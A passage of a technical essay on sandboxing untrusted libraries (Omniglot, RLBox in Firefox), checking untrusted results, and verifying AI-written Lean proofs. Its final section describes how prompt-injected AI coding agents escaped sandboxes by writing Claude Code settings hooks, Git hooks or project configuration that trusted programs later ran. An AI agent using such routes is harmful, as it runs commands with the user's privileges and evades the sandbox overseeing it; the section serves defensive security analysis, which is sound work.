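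Rust also restricts aliasing, which means having more than one reference to the same memory. A program may have several references for reading a value or one for changing it, but not both at once. C libraries can easily break this rule. For example, an encryption function might overwrite its input with the result and return a pointer to the same buffer. If the Rust program treats the input and the result as separate, the compiler may make incorrect optimisations.

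Omniglot can't track where a C library got its pointers, so it assumes any of them might overlap. Its `OGMutRef` type uses standard Rust features to tell the compiler not to rely on Rust's usual aliasing rules for this memory.

Overlapping pointers can also make an earlier check out of date. *Encapsulated Functions* (Schuermann, Thomas and Levy, 2023), which describes the framework's predecessor, gives the example of a library that returns two pointers to the same byte, one for a boolean and one for an 8-bit integer. If the program checks the boolean and then writes 2 through the integer pointer, the integer is valid but the boolean no longer is, even though the library hasn't run since the check.

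Omniglot prevents this by limiting how long a checked value remains usable. Rust's compiler already tracks the lifetime of every reference, and Omniglot ties each `OGVal` to a marker called an access scope. Writing to the library's memory or calling the library ends the current scope, and a program that uses the old `OGVal` after that doesn't compile. In Schuermann and colleagues' example, a program checks a four-byte array, prints it and passes it to a compression library. The program must recheck the array before printing it again after the call.

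A second marker, the allocation scope, does the same for memory that the program might free. Together the markers work like locks, but the compiler enforces them, so they don't slow the program down and can't cause deadlocks.

RLBox's `freeze` handles the same problem by checking at runtime whether a value has changed. Omniglot avoids both this comparison and the copy, but requires that the library never run while the Rust program holds a reference to the library's memory. In 2020, Garfinkel and colleagues suggested that Rust's type system could simplify validators that guard against double fetches.

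### What the checks cost

Schuermann and colleagues tested Omniglot with three libraries in Tock, an operating system for small devices, and three on Linux. They compared it with ordinary unchecked calls and with isolation alone.

| Library and task | System | Unchecked | Isolation only | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoLib, authenticating 4 kB of data | Tock | 9,105 µs | 9,145 µs | 9,145 µs |
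| LittleFS, writing and reading a file | Tock | 3,115 µs | 3,743 µs | 3,764 µs |
| LwIP, answering a network ping | Tock | 51.7 µs | 78.7 µs | 81.4 µs |
| Brotli, compressing and decompressing text | Linux | 3.12 ms | 3.14 ms | 3.14 ms |
| libsodium, hashing 32 kB of data | Linux | 51.6 µs | 53.4 µs | 53.4 µs |
| libpng, decoding a small image | Linux | 353 µs | 398 µs | 401 µs |

The checks added at most 3.4% to the overhead of isolation. Overall, though, the LwIP test took about 57% longer than with unchecked calls, almost entirely because of the isolation. LwIP's task is so short that switching in and out of the sandbox takes up a large part of the time.

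Checking text is slower than checking numbers because Omniglot has to examine every character. On Linux, checking 8 kB of text took 71 microseconds, while checking the same amount of 8-bit integers took less than 2 nanoseconds. Most of the tests handled little text, so a program that receives large amounts of it from a fast library could have a higher overhead than the table shows.

The Omniglot paper also compares Omniglot with Sandcrust, which runs the library in a separate process and copies data back and forth. Sandcrust gives similar protection, but an empty call took 10.9 microseconds, compared with 0.1 for Omniglot and 0.014 for an unchecked call. Sandcrust also fell further behind as images got larger, because it had more data to copy. Omniglot took longer to start, at 4.1 milliseconds compared with 1.8 for Sandcrust.

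### What Omniglot leaves to the programmer

The objection about faulty validators largely doesn't apply to Rust's own rules, because Omniglot supplies the checks for many of Rust's basic types. Programmers don't have to write a new one for every boolean or string. But Omniglot doesn't check whether a valid value makes sense to the application or whether a result is correct. For example, it accepts a row number of 900 because 900 is a valid integer. If the program then uses that number as a position in an ordinary Rust array that is too short, Rust's bounds check stops the program before it writes to the wrong memory. If the program uses `unsafe` code to skip that check, Omniglot offers no protection.

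The strength of the guarantee also depends on the operating system. In Tock, the library can't bypass the memory protection or start its own threads, so Omniglot can run a library that an attacker controls. The Linux version is weaker. It uses Intel processors' memory protection keys, which a malicious library could bypass with system calls. The library could also start a thread that changes data after Omniglot has checked it. Programmers have to inspect the library for such behaviour or block the system calls with another tool. Without either precaution, the Linux version is suitable only for libraries that may have bugs but aren't malicious.

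Existing Rust programs need changes to use Omniglot, because its functions don't match those of Rust's ordinary interface to C. Schuermann and colleagues found most of this work mechanical, but no tool automates it. Omniglot also requires every library function to return normally. libpng reports errors with `longjmp`, so the team had to write a C wrapper that turns these jumps into ordinary error codes.

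Rust has no complete formal definition of undefined behaviour, so Schuermann and colleagues designed Omniglot around the rules known at the time. They haven't proved the framework correct, and programmers have to trust its roughly 7,000 lines of code as well as the Rust compiler.

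## RLBox in Firefox: porting effort, cost and present use

RLBox has been used in practice for longer than Omniglot. Narayan and colleagues first used it in a research version of Firefox to sandbox six libraries: libjpeg and libpng for images, libtheora and libvpx for video, libvorbis for audio, and zlib for compressed web pages. Mozilla has shipped a production version since 2020, which sandboxes different libraries.

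### The work of porting six libraries

| | libjpeg | libpng | zlib | libtheora | libvpx | libvorbis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-days | Not reported | Not reported | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Lines of browser code before | 720 | 847 | 649 | 220 | 286 | 328 |
| Lines of browser code after | 1,058 | 1,317 | 757 | 297 | 368 | 395 |
| Automatic pointer translations | 47 | 101 | 11 | 44 | 55 | 39 |
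| Automatic bounds checks | 64 | 25 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| Places that need validation | 28 | 51 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Different validators | 11 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Narayan and colleagues report that porting a library took a little over two days on average and added about 180 lines. They say the code grew by 25%, although their line counts give about 37%. The two-day average covers only four libraries because it excludes libjpeg and libpng, which they ported while still building RLBox. Those two account for 808 of the 1,142 added lines and 79 of the 100 places that need validation, so the two-day average probably understates the work for a complicated library. The people who did the porting had also designed RLBox.

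RLBox generated 297 pointer translations, 138 bounds checks, and 607 lines of code for passing parameters and results across the sandbox boundary. Without it, a programmer would have had to find by hand all 297 places that needed a translation, and missing one could have created a write gadget.

That left 100 places where the browser needed an ordinary value. They could share 35 validators, which averaged two to four lines. Writing these validators was still the hardest part of the port, because RLBox can't generate them. Unlike a pointer check, each depends on what the value means to the library and the browser.

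Smaller programs took less time. The team sandboxed Apache's Markdown library in one person-day, adding or changing about 300 lines of code. Sandboxing a password-hashing library for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers, took about two hours and 75 lines of code.

### What the boundary costs

Narayan and colleagues measured an empty function call under each kind of isolation. Their software fault isolation came from Native Client.

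| Type of call | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary call | 0.02 µs |
| Software fault isolation | 0.22 µs |
| Separate process, spinlocks | 0.47 µs |
| Separate process, condition variables | 7.4 µs |

A process waiting on a spinlock keeps checking a shared variable until its turn comes, which is fast but occupies a processor core. With condition variables, the operating system suspends the process and wakes it later. If the browser makes one call for each row of an 800-row image, software fault isolation adds about 160 microseconds in total, while condition variables add almost 6 milliseconds.

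RLBox's own checks added less than 1% to the time for displaying JPEG and PNG images in a sandbox. The isolation itself added more overhead. On 11 websites, software fault isolation increased page-load time by 3% and peak memory use by 25%, while separate processes increased them by 13% and 18%. The extra memory use is temporary because Firefox can destroy a sandbox after decoding.

Memory use depends on how many sandboxes the browser creates. The prototype used a separate sandbox for each combination of browser process, library, website origin and type of content. A compromised image decoder could therefore affect other images from the same origin, but not those from other origins. A sandbox for every image would have limited the damage further, but Narayan and colleagues found the overhead too high.

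### Zero-cost transitions

A called function must return to the right address and leave certain registers and the caller's part of the stack as it found them. Ordinary compilers generate code that follows these conventions. A traditional SFI system accepts machine code that may not follow them, so it needs transition code around every call. This code saves the host's registers, clears any that might hold secrets, and switches to a separate stack. It reverses these steps when the library returns.

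Such transitions can account for most of the overhead of sandboxing a library that exchanges many short calls with its host. They made font rendering so slow that Mozilla couldn't ship a sandboxed version of the font library Graphite, according to *Isolation without Taxation* (2022).

WebAssembly makes most of this work unnecessary. A WebAssembly program has no instruction for changing a particular processor register or overwriting a return address. The compiler controls both, so the machine code it produces follows the conventions even if the library is malicious. *Isolation Without Taxation* (Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues, 2021) calls transitions that consist of a simple function call "zero-cost". WebAssembly meets the theoretical conditions that make them safe, according to UC San Diego's *This Framework Will Improve the Security of All Firefox Users*. Programmers also can't make mistakes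 in transition code that no longer exists, although the browser now depends on the compiler to get the conventions right.

Narayan and colleagues reported that this change reduced RLBox's overhead by "800%", which presumably means the old overhead was eight or nine times the new one. The name "zero-cost" applies only to the crossing. In a test that repeatedly laid out text in a Graphite font, the library still ran 85% slower than without a sandbox, and Firefox's font rendering ran 50% slower. The researchers blamed immature WebAssembly compilers and said users wouldn't notice the difference, since network delays and heavy media usually slow pages down more.

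### From Graphite to six libraries

Graphite, which arranges the characters of certain complex fonts, was the first library to ship in an RLBox sandbox. In February 2020, Mozilla explained that Graphite was too small to justify its own process and that rewriting it in Rust would be a poor use of engineers' time. Few websites use Graphite fonts, but a malicious font could have compromised the page that loaded it. The sandboxed version reached Linux users in Firefox 74 and Mac users in Firefox 75.

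Mozilla extended RLBox to all supported desktop and mobile platforms with Firefox 95 in December 2021. That version sandboxed Graphite, the spelling checker Hunspell, and Ogg, a library for a format that holds audio and video. Expat, which parses XML documents, and WOFF2, which decompresses web fonts, were due to follow in Firefox 96, according to Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again*. Firefox's current source documentation also lists a sixth library, SoundTouch, which processes audio.

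Expat gave the developers more trouble than the prototype's two-day average suggests. The beta version of Firefox 96 crashed so often that one participant in Mozilla's bug tracker didn't want to release it without a fix. The developers were working on code that sends XML into the sandbox in chunks, and one of them proposed a threshold of 1 MB for released versions and 1,024 bytes for debug builds, so that the chunking code would run often during testing.

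The port also exposed a flaw in Expat. While investigating crashes that appeared after the change to RLBox, the developers found a bug that they assumed was specific to Firefox's copy of the library, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 96. The bug also affected Expat more widely and later became CVE-2022-40674.

*Mohabi* (Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes sandboxing a much larger component, Firefox's JavaScript engine. Three of the paper's co-authors are Mozilla engineers. In 2020, Narayan and colleagues called sandboxing such an engine "largely ineffectual", because an attacker who controls it can already run any script on the page.

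### Compiling to WebAssembly and back to C

Firefox contains no WebAssembly files for these libraries. Mozilla uses WebAssembly only as an intermediate step when it builds the browser:

1. Clang, the compiler that Mozilla uses for Firefox, turns the library's source code into WebAssembly.
2. A program called wasm2c translates the WebAssembly into C.
3. Clang compiles this C code along with the rest of Firefox.

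The translated code keeps WebAssembly's limits on where the library can read, write and jump.

The first production version used a separate code generator, Cranelift, for the second half of the process. Mozilla replaced it with wasm2c because maintaining two code generators complicated the build. With wasm2c, Firefox's debugging and crash-reporting tools also work on sandboxed code. Clang can copy a short sandboxed function into the browser code that calls it, which removes the call.

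### Types without isolation

Developers can also build Firefox with the noop sandbox, which provides no isolation. It is the default on big-endian processors, which store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from WebAssembly.

The validators still run in this build, so they can catch bad values from a buggy library. But an attacker who takes over the library can write directly to the browser's memory.

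The noop build also has the problem with shared callback addresses described earlier. Mozilla identifies WOFF2 and Hunspell as the two libraries that could be affected. Firefox avoids the problem for WOFF2 by calling the host function directly instead of registering a callback. Hunspell needs its callbacks to read dictionary files, so its safety depends on Firefox using it only on the main thread.

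### Why the image and video decoders are missing

None of the prototype's six libraries is on the current list, so the JPEG decoder that inspired much of RLBox's design runs in Firefox without an RLBox sandbox. Mozilla doesn't explain why in its announcements, source documentation or tracking bugs.

Mozilla's *[meta] Toolkit for sandboxing third-parties libraries in Firefox*, the original proposal, gave libpng as an example of a library to protect. By 2020, developers had begun sandboxing libvorbis and needed a newer version of RLBox for patterns they had encountered, according to Mozilla's *RLBox*.

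The closest thing to an explanation concerns a different image library, libwebp. After a libwebp vulnerability forced an emergency Firefox release in 2023, someone asked whether RLBox protected the library. Someone replied in Mozilla's *[meta] Libraries/components to sandbox using RLBox* that it didn't and that "performance may have been an issue". They suggested reconsidering this now that RLBox supported SIMD, processor instructions that handle several values at once.

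Performance is also a plausible reason for leaving out libjpeg and libpng. In the prototype, software fault isolation slowed decoding by 23% to 32% for most JPEG images and by about 80% for the most compressed ones. The delays were under 1.5 milliseconds, but Narayan and colleagues measured them with Native Client, which was faster than WebAssembly at the time. In 2021, Mozilla said that some components, which it didn't name, were too sensitive to performance for RLBox or shared too much memory with the rest of the program. It also said that Firefox already ran audio and video codecs in a dedicated process with few privileges. This may have made RLBox less urgent for libtheora and libvpx, though it doesn't explain why zlib was left out.

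A bug that Mozilla disclosed in May 2026 shows why the missing image decoders matter. A compromised web-content process could send a wallpaper image to Firefox's privileged parent process, which would decode it. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, an attacker could have combined this bug with a vulnerability in an image decoder to escape the content process's sandbox.

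### Paying for bypasses

In August 2020, Mozilla began paying researchers who found ways around Firefox's internal defences (*Bug Bounty Program Updates*, 2020). It extended the rewards to RLBox in 2021, and researchers can claim one for bypassing the sandbox even if they haven't found a flaw in the library inside it.

Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* lets researchers add a memory-corruption flaw to the library themselves. They then have to do one of two things:

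- Use the flaw to run their own code in the content process outside the sandbox, or make a convincing case that they could.
- Make the library send output across the boundary that leads Firefox to make an "incorrect security-relevant decision".

Mozilla did not require people reporting a missing check in the browser to find a real library flaw as well, which matches the researchers' assumption that an attacker already controls the library. With such a requirement, someone who noticed a missing check might have been unable to report it until an unrelated bug turned up in Expat or Graphite, and by then attackers could have been using both.

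The second option also makes the rule broader than the one for V8's heap sandbox, which covers only memory corruption outside the sandbox. A library that caused Firefox to trust the wrong file could qualify without corrupting any of the browser's memory.

A bypass that starts from a planted flaw earns up to $3,000. If a researcher can trigger the whole attack without a planted flaw, Mozilla pays for the vulnerability and adds a 50% bonus. The top reward of $20,000 is mainly for attacks that take over the parent process. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) made this limit stricter. An RLBox bypass normally lets an attacker reach only the content process, which has its own sandbox.

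### Flaws at the boundary

Mozilla's public records contain at least one escape from RLBox and several bugs in the code around it.

An early crash in Firefox's Expat code led to corrections in RLBox itself. In *Fix some pointer arithmetic issues in RLBox*, Holley changed the check that newly allocated memory ends inside the sandbox to use the number of bytes instead of the number of elements. He also found that a function for transferring data allocated twice the memory it needed but copied only half the data, so the two mistakes partly hid each other.

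A later bug was in Firefox's Expat driver, the browser code that exchanges data with the sandboxed parser. An out-of-bounds read could have crashed the driver, according to a Mozilla advisory quoted by the vulnerability database Vulners. Vulners lists the bug as medium severity, with no effect on the confidentiality or integrity of data. In 2024, developers fixed a memory error in the code that creates sandboxes, recorded in Mozilla's *Crash in [@ arena_dalloc*. They handled it as a security bug, but a crash while creating a sandbox doesn't show that a compromised library could have escaped from one.

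The clearest case is bug 2029813, which Mozilla disclosed in May 2026 after auditing Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models. It allowed sandboxed code to escape RLBox through a gap in the logic that checks values as Firefox copies them out of the sandbox. Mozilla didn't specify in its short description whether the gap was in RLBox's shared code, which could affect every sandboxed library, or in the checks for a single library.

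Mozilla chose this bug and 11 others to describe from a much larger number of recent fixes, by a process it called "somewhat arbitrary", so the sample is too limited to estimate how often such bugs occur. The bug confirms that an attacker could get past RLBox without breaking WebAssembly's memory isolation, by exploiting a faulty check on values leaving the sandbox.

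## Results that are safe to read but wrong

A compromised library can return a wrong answer even if the validators are flawless. A validator checks the output using information the host already has, such as the size of its own buffer, so it must accept every output that would be right for some input. A compromised image decoder can therefore return the wrong picture and still pass every check.

To catch a result that is safe to read but wrong, the host has to compare the output with the input. Suppose it asks a sandboxed routine to sort [3, 1, 2] and gets back [1, 1, 1]. The list has the right length, each number is in the right range, and no number is smaller than the one before it. But it fails a permutation check, which tests whether the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The host still needs the order check, because the permutation check alone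 would accept [3, 1, 2] returned unsorted. Together the two checks define sorting, so any output that passes both is correct.

A result checker is a program that tests an output against its input in this way, without trusting the code that produced the output. Many tasks have no checker as simple as the one for sorting, and for those tasks the amount of damage a wrong answer can do matters more.

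### Pictures and scripts

Narayan and colleagues distinguish passive content, such as images and fonts, from active content, such as the JavaScript that zlib decompresses. A false script is more dangerous than a false image, which can only mislead the user, because the script runs as part of the page. It therefore matters which libraries share a sandbox.

Before RLBox, Firefox's developers were mostly exploring a single sandboxed process for certain media libraries. An attacker could then break in through the weakest library and use the power of the most capable one. If libvorbis shared a sandbox with zlib, for example, a malicious sound file could change a page's scripts. The RLBox prototype's finer division of sandboxes prevents this, and each part of it blocks a different route:

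- A sandbox for each browser process protects other tabs and browsing profiles.
- A sandbox for each library keeps a bug in libvorbis from affecting zlib.
- A sandbox for each origin keeps a file from sites.google.com from affecting content from pay.google.com.
- A sandbox for each content type keeps a malicious font from affecting a script, even if zlib decompresses both.

The last rule matters most for scripts. An attacker who can upload only passive content never reaches the copy of zlib that handles scripts, and an attacker who can already supply the site's scripts has little need to exploit a bug in zlib.

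This division limits the damage from a false output but doesn't detect one. On a site where many people upload pictures, one user's file could still change or expose another user's picture.

For some scripts, the browser can also check the result. The Subresource Integrity web standard lets a page include a cryptographic hash of a script, a short fingerprint that is impractical to forge. The browser computes the hash of the decompressed script and refuses to run the script if it doesn't match the hash in the page. This works only because someone with the correct script computed its hash beforehand.

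### Checking a matrix product

Some results are much cheaper to check than to compute, even if nobody knows the answer in advance. The standard example is a test for matrix multiplication named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose the host sends these matrices to a sandboxed library:

```
A = [[1, 2],      B = [[5, 6],
     [3, 4]]           [7, 8]]
```

The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the library returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The host picks a random vector r whose entries are all 0 or 1. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is the true product, the two always agree. The host never has to compute A times B. There are four possible vectors here:

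| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

Two of the four vectors expose the error. For a wrong product of any size, at least half of the vectors do. The difference D between the true product and C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. If every other entry of r is fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of Dr by a nonzero amount. The ith entry of Dr can therefore be zero for at most one of the two choices, and the host finds a mismatch whenever it isn't zero.

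One round misses an error with probability at most 1/2, so 20 independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 2^-20, or about one in a million.

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. A round of the test takes at most 3n², because it multiplies a matrix by a vector three times. For n = 1,000, recomputing the product takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take at most 60 million. For n = 10,000, the figures are a trillion and at most 6 billion. The test saves nothing in the 2 × 2 example, where recomputing the product takes only 8 multiplications. Faster multiplication methods reduce the difference for large matrices, but the work in every known method still grows faster than n².

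The test also assumes exact arithmetic. If the matrices contain rounded decimals, the host has to allow small differences, and a compromised library can hide errors within that allowance.

The library must not be able to predict the vectors. If it could predict that the host would use (1, 1), it could return [[19, 22], [44, 49]]. The bottom row is wrong, but it still adds up to 93, so the product passes. Using 20 vectors doesn't help if the library can predict them all. It can pass the test with a wrong product by changing one row in a way that satisfies 20 linear equations, one for each vector. Such a change always exists if the row has more than 20 entries.

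The host should therefore copy the product into its own memory before choosing the vectors, and choose them using a random number generator that the sandbox can't read or influence. It should also stop using the library after a failed test, because a library that could keep submitting wrong products would have a better than even chance of getting one accepted within a million tries.

### Answers that come with proof

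Freivalds' test needs nothing from the library except the product. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's work on program checking was also mainly about programs that return only their usual output, according to *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010). McConnell and colleagues prefer to change the program into a certifying algorithm, which returns its answer together with a witness, extra data that makes the answer easy to verify.

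For example, suppose a library returns 12 as the largest number that divides both 48 and 36. Checking that 12 divides both is easy, but it doesn't rule out a larger divisor. The library can rule one out by also returning the multipliers 1 and −1, because 48 × 1 + 36 × (−1) = 12. Any number that divides 48 and 36 must also divide this sum, so it can't be larger than 12. If the library wrongly returned 6, no integer multipliers would give that sum, since every such sum is a multiple of 12.

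McConnell and colleagues use the example of a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and ask whether two colours are enough to give the ends of every line different colours. An ordinary program answers yes or no, and either answer is a valid boolean. A certifying program returns one of two witnesses:

- If the answer is yes, it returns a colouring, and the checker looks at every line to confirm that its ends have different colours.
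- If the answer is no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate around a loop, which is impossible when the number is odd. The checker confirms that the lines exist in the graph, form a loop and are odd in number.

The user doesn't need to know how the program found the loop, or why every graph that can't be coloured this way contains one.

McConnell and colleagues were concerned with bugs, but their method also works against an attacker. A valid witness proves the answer no matter who produced it, and these checkers make no random choices that the host would have to keep secret. The witness is still tainted data. If a colouring refers to point 900 in a graph of 10 points, a checker that doesn't validate the point number could read outside its own memory. A compromised library can also withhold a valid witness, leaving the host without an answer. If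 several answers are correct, it can return the one that suits the attacker. For example, a route planner could return whichever of two equally short routes passes a particular shop.

The checker has to be correct, but it is usually much simpler than the program it checks. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes earlier work in which researchers formally verified checkers from LEDA, a library of algorithms. Result checking became established in LEDA after a bug in its code for testing whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines.

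McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory course. They also prove that every deterministic program can have a weak form of certification without becoming much slower, but the construction is of limited use because it requires a formal proof that the program is correct. For many practical problems, nobody has found a natural witness.

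### AI-written proofs

A mathematical proof is itself a witness. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write theorems and proofs, and a computer then checks every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows even if an untrusted AI model wrote the proof, provided that Lean itself is sound. (In 2026, Lean's website announced a public benchmark of independent proof checkers, which can test that assumption.)

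On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

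OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority of the results, which have not been formalized, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

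A Lean version largely removes this concern about the logic, but it proves only the statement written in Lean, so someone still has to confirm that this statement means what the mathematicians intended. If an AI model translates "there are infinitely many odd numbers" as "there are infinitely many prime numbers", Lean will accept a correct proof of the second statement.

That example comes from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), which also gives a less obvious one. A text defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. The text then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Lean's standard function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this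 function sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the proof. Nothing in Lean's output shows that the original claim was about a number that doesn't exist.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can detect every such case across all possible texts. A mathematician can still read one particular theorem and judge whether its translation is faithful.

Checking translations with more AI has gone badly at least once. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It relied mainly on other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had Lean versions, but a reader, Jack McCarthy, said he couldn't find one without a fatal error.

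It is safer to settle the theorem statement before the AI model writes the proof. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping theorem statements in a separate directory and using SafeVerify and Comparator to check finished proofs against them. Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs similarly uses reviewed problems and checks solutions automatically. This keeps the model from changing the theorem to suit its proof, but it doesn't help if the original statement was wrong. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI had AI write 18 of the Lean statements and acknowledges that errors may remain.

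A formal proof can also differ from the written proof published with it. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Anyone who took the fact that Lean accepted the proof as a check on the written argument would have been misled.

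Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, published in September 2026. In one lemma, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of one function to control m derivatives of another, but the corresponding Lean proof uses m + 5. The Lean result is therefore weaker than the one in the paper. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

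How much this matters depends on how people use the proof. Someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true can read the formal statement and rely on Lean, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper needs to know whether that lemma was checked.

### When there is no cheap checker

Decompression has no obvious quick check like Freivalds' test. The direct way to check the output is to decompress the data again with trusted code, but a host that has such code could use it instead of the sandboxed code. Image decoding has the same problem. For a summary or translation, it may not even be clear what a correct answer is.

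The host can run two different decoders in separate sandboxes and reject the image if their outputs differ. Running the same decoder twice would catch a random hardware fault but not an attack, since a malicious file would probably compromise both copies in the same way. Even decoders written by different teams may share code or contain the same misreading of the specification. Uncompromised decoders can also round colours slightly differently, so the host has to tolerate small differences. Using two decoders roughly doubles the work, and a mismatch doesn't show which output is right.

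The host can also recheck a random sample of outputs with slower, trusted code. If 500 images are wrong and the host rechecks 1% of all its images, it has more than a 99% chance of catching at least one error. If only one image is wrong, the chance is 1%. Sampling is therefore good for estimating how often a component fails but poor at stopping an attacker who needs to change just one photographed cheque. As with Freivalds' test, the host must keep its choice of what to check hidden from the component. It must also wait for the check to finish before acting on a sampled output, or it may discover the error too late.

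Expert review often relies on sampling too, but the sample is rarely random. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Because he chose papers from his own field, his reading can't give an error rate for the whole collection. Even a random sample of 30 could easily miss rare errors. If 10 of the 722 manuscripts were wrong, a reader who never overlooked a mistake would have about a 35% chance of finding at least one in such a sample.

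## Where the outputs of sandboxed AI-written code are trusted

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read files, edit them and run commands. Many agents run their commands in a sandbox, because the model may make mistakes or follow malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection). But people still open the files the code produces in an editor, load its results into another program, put its text on a web page or use its test scores to choose between models. Here, "host" means the programs that handle these outputs. They often run with the user's full rights.

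| Output | What acts on it | Missing check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in a shared folder | An editor, Git or a build server | Could the sandbox have written a file that names commands to run? | Make such files read-only, or stop sharing the folder |
| Structured data | Code that rebuilds program objects | May this data create the object it describes? | Use plain data, or permit only listed objects |
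| Text | A browser, database or shell | Will any of the text run as code? | Encode the text for its destination, or send it separately from the command |
| Test results and scores | A researcher, leaderboard or training run | Could the graded code have affected the grade? | Grade in a separate process, with answers the code can't read |

### Files in a shared workspace

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads project settings from `.claude/settings.json`. These can include hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a flaw in how Claude Code's sandbox protected this file. Before Claude Code 2.1.2, the sandbox made a related settings file read-only but left `settings.json` unprotected if it didn't exist at startup. The folder was writable,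 so malicious code in the sandbox could create the file with hooks in it. Claude Code would then run those hooks with the host's privileges the next time it restarted.

The sandboxed code only wrote a file in a folder where it was allowed to write, although the entry calls this a sandbox escape. Claude Code ran the commands itself. It was a confused deputy, because it treated the settings as the user's own without checking who could have written them.

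A similar flaw in the code editor Cursor involved Git, the version-control program that most developers use. Git keeps each project's settings and hook scripts in a folder called `.git`. According to MITRE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), versions of Cursor before 2.5 didn't properly protect this folder from the agent. An agent manipulated by prompt injection could change the hooks, and Git would later run them outside the sandbox without any action by the user. Git was working as designed, so Cursor's developers had to fix the problem by restricting what the agent could write.

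*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes escapes and bypasses that researchers at the security company Pillar found in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load, scan or treat as safe. The researchers were looking for escapes, so their findings don't show how common such flaws are in agents generally, but they do suggest that shared files are an easier target than the sandbox mechanism.

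Dangerous settings can also come with a project that someone else prepared. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, reports that Manifold Security found eight flaws of this kind in seven coding agents. When these agents start, they call Git to find out what has changed in the project, and Git may then run a command named in the project's configuration, outside the sandbox and without the user's approval. In two of the agents, the command ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Blocking the sandbox's writes wouldn't help, because the settings were there before the agent started. The agent's startup code would have to call Git in a way that ignores commands in the project's configuration.

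Continuous integration servers, which automatically build and test proposed changes to a project, have the same problem, often with no user present to approve anything. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes research by Adversa AI on coding agents that start helper programs named in project files. On a developer's computer, the agent first asks whether the user trusts the folder. Claude Code does not ask when it runs on a build server, so a change proposed by an outsider could start a program that can reach the server's passwords and signing certificates. One fix would be to process outsiders' changes on a server that holds no such credentials.

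NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking the agent from writing to configuration files anywhere, even inside its own workspace. This is sensible, but someone has to keep the list of configuration files up to date, the same drawback that Hardy saw in protecting Tymshare's files one by one. The Claude Code flaw shows that the list must also include files that don't exist yet. NVIDIA also recommends sandboxing the whole editor, including its hooks and helper programs, so that a file missing from the list does less damage.

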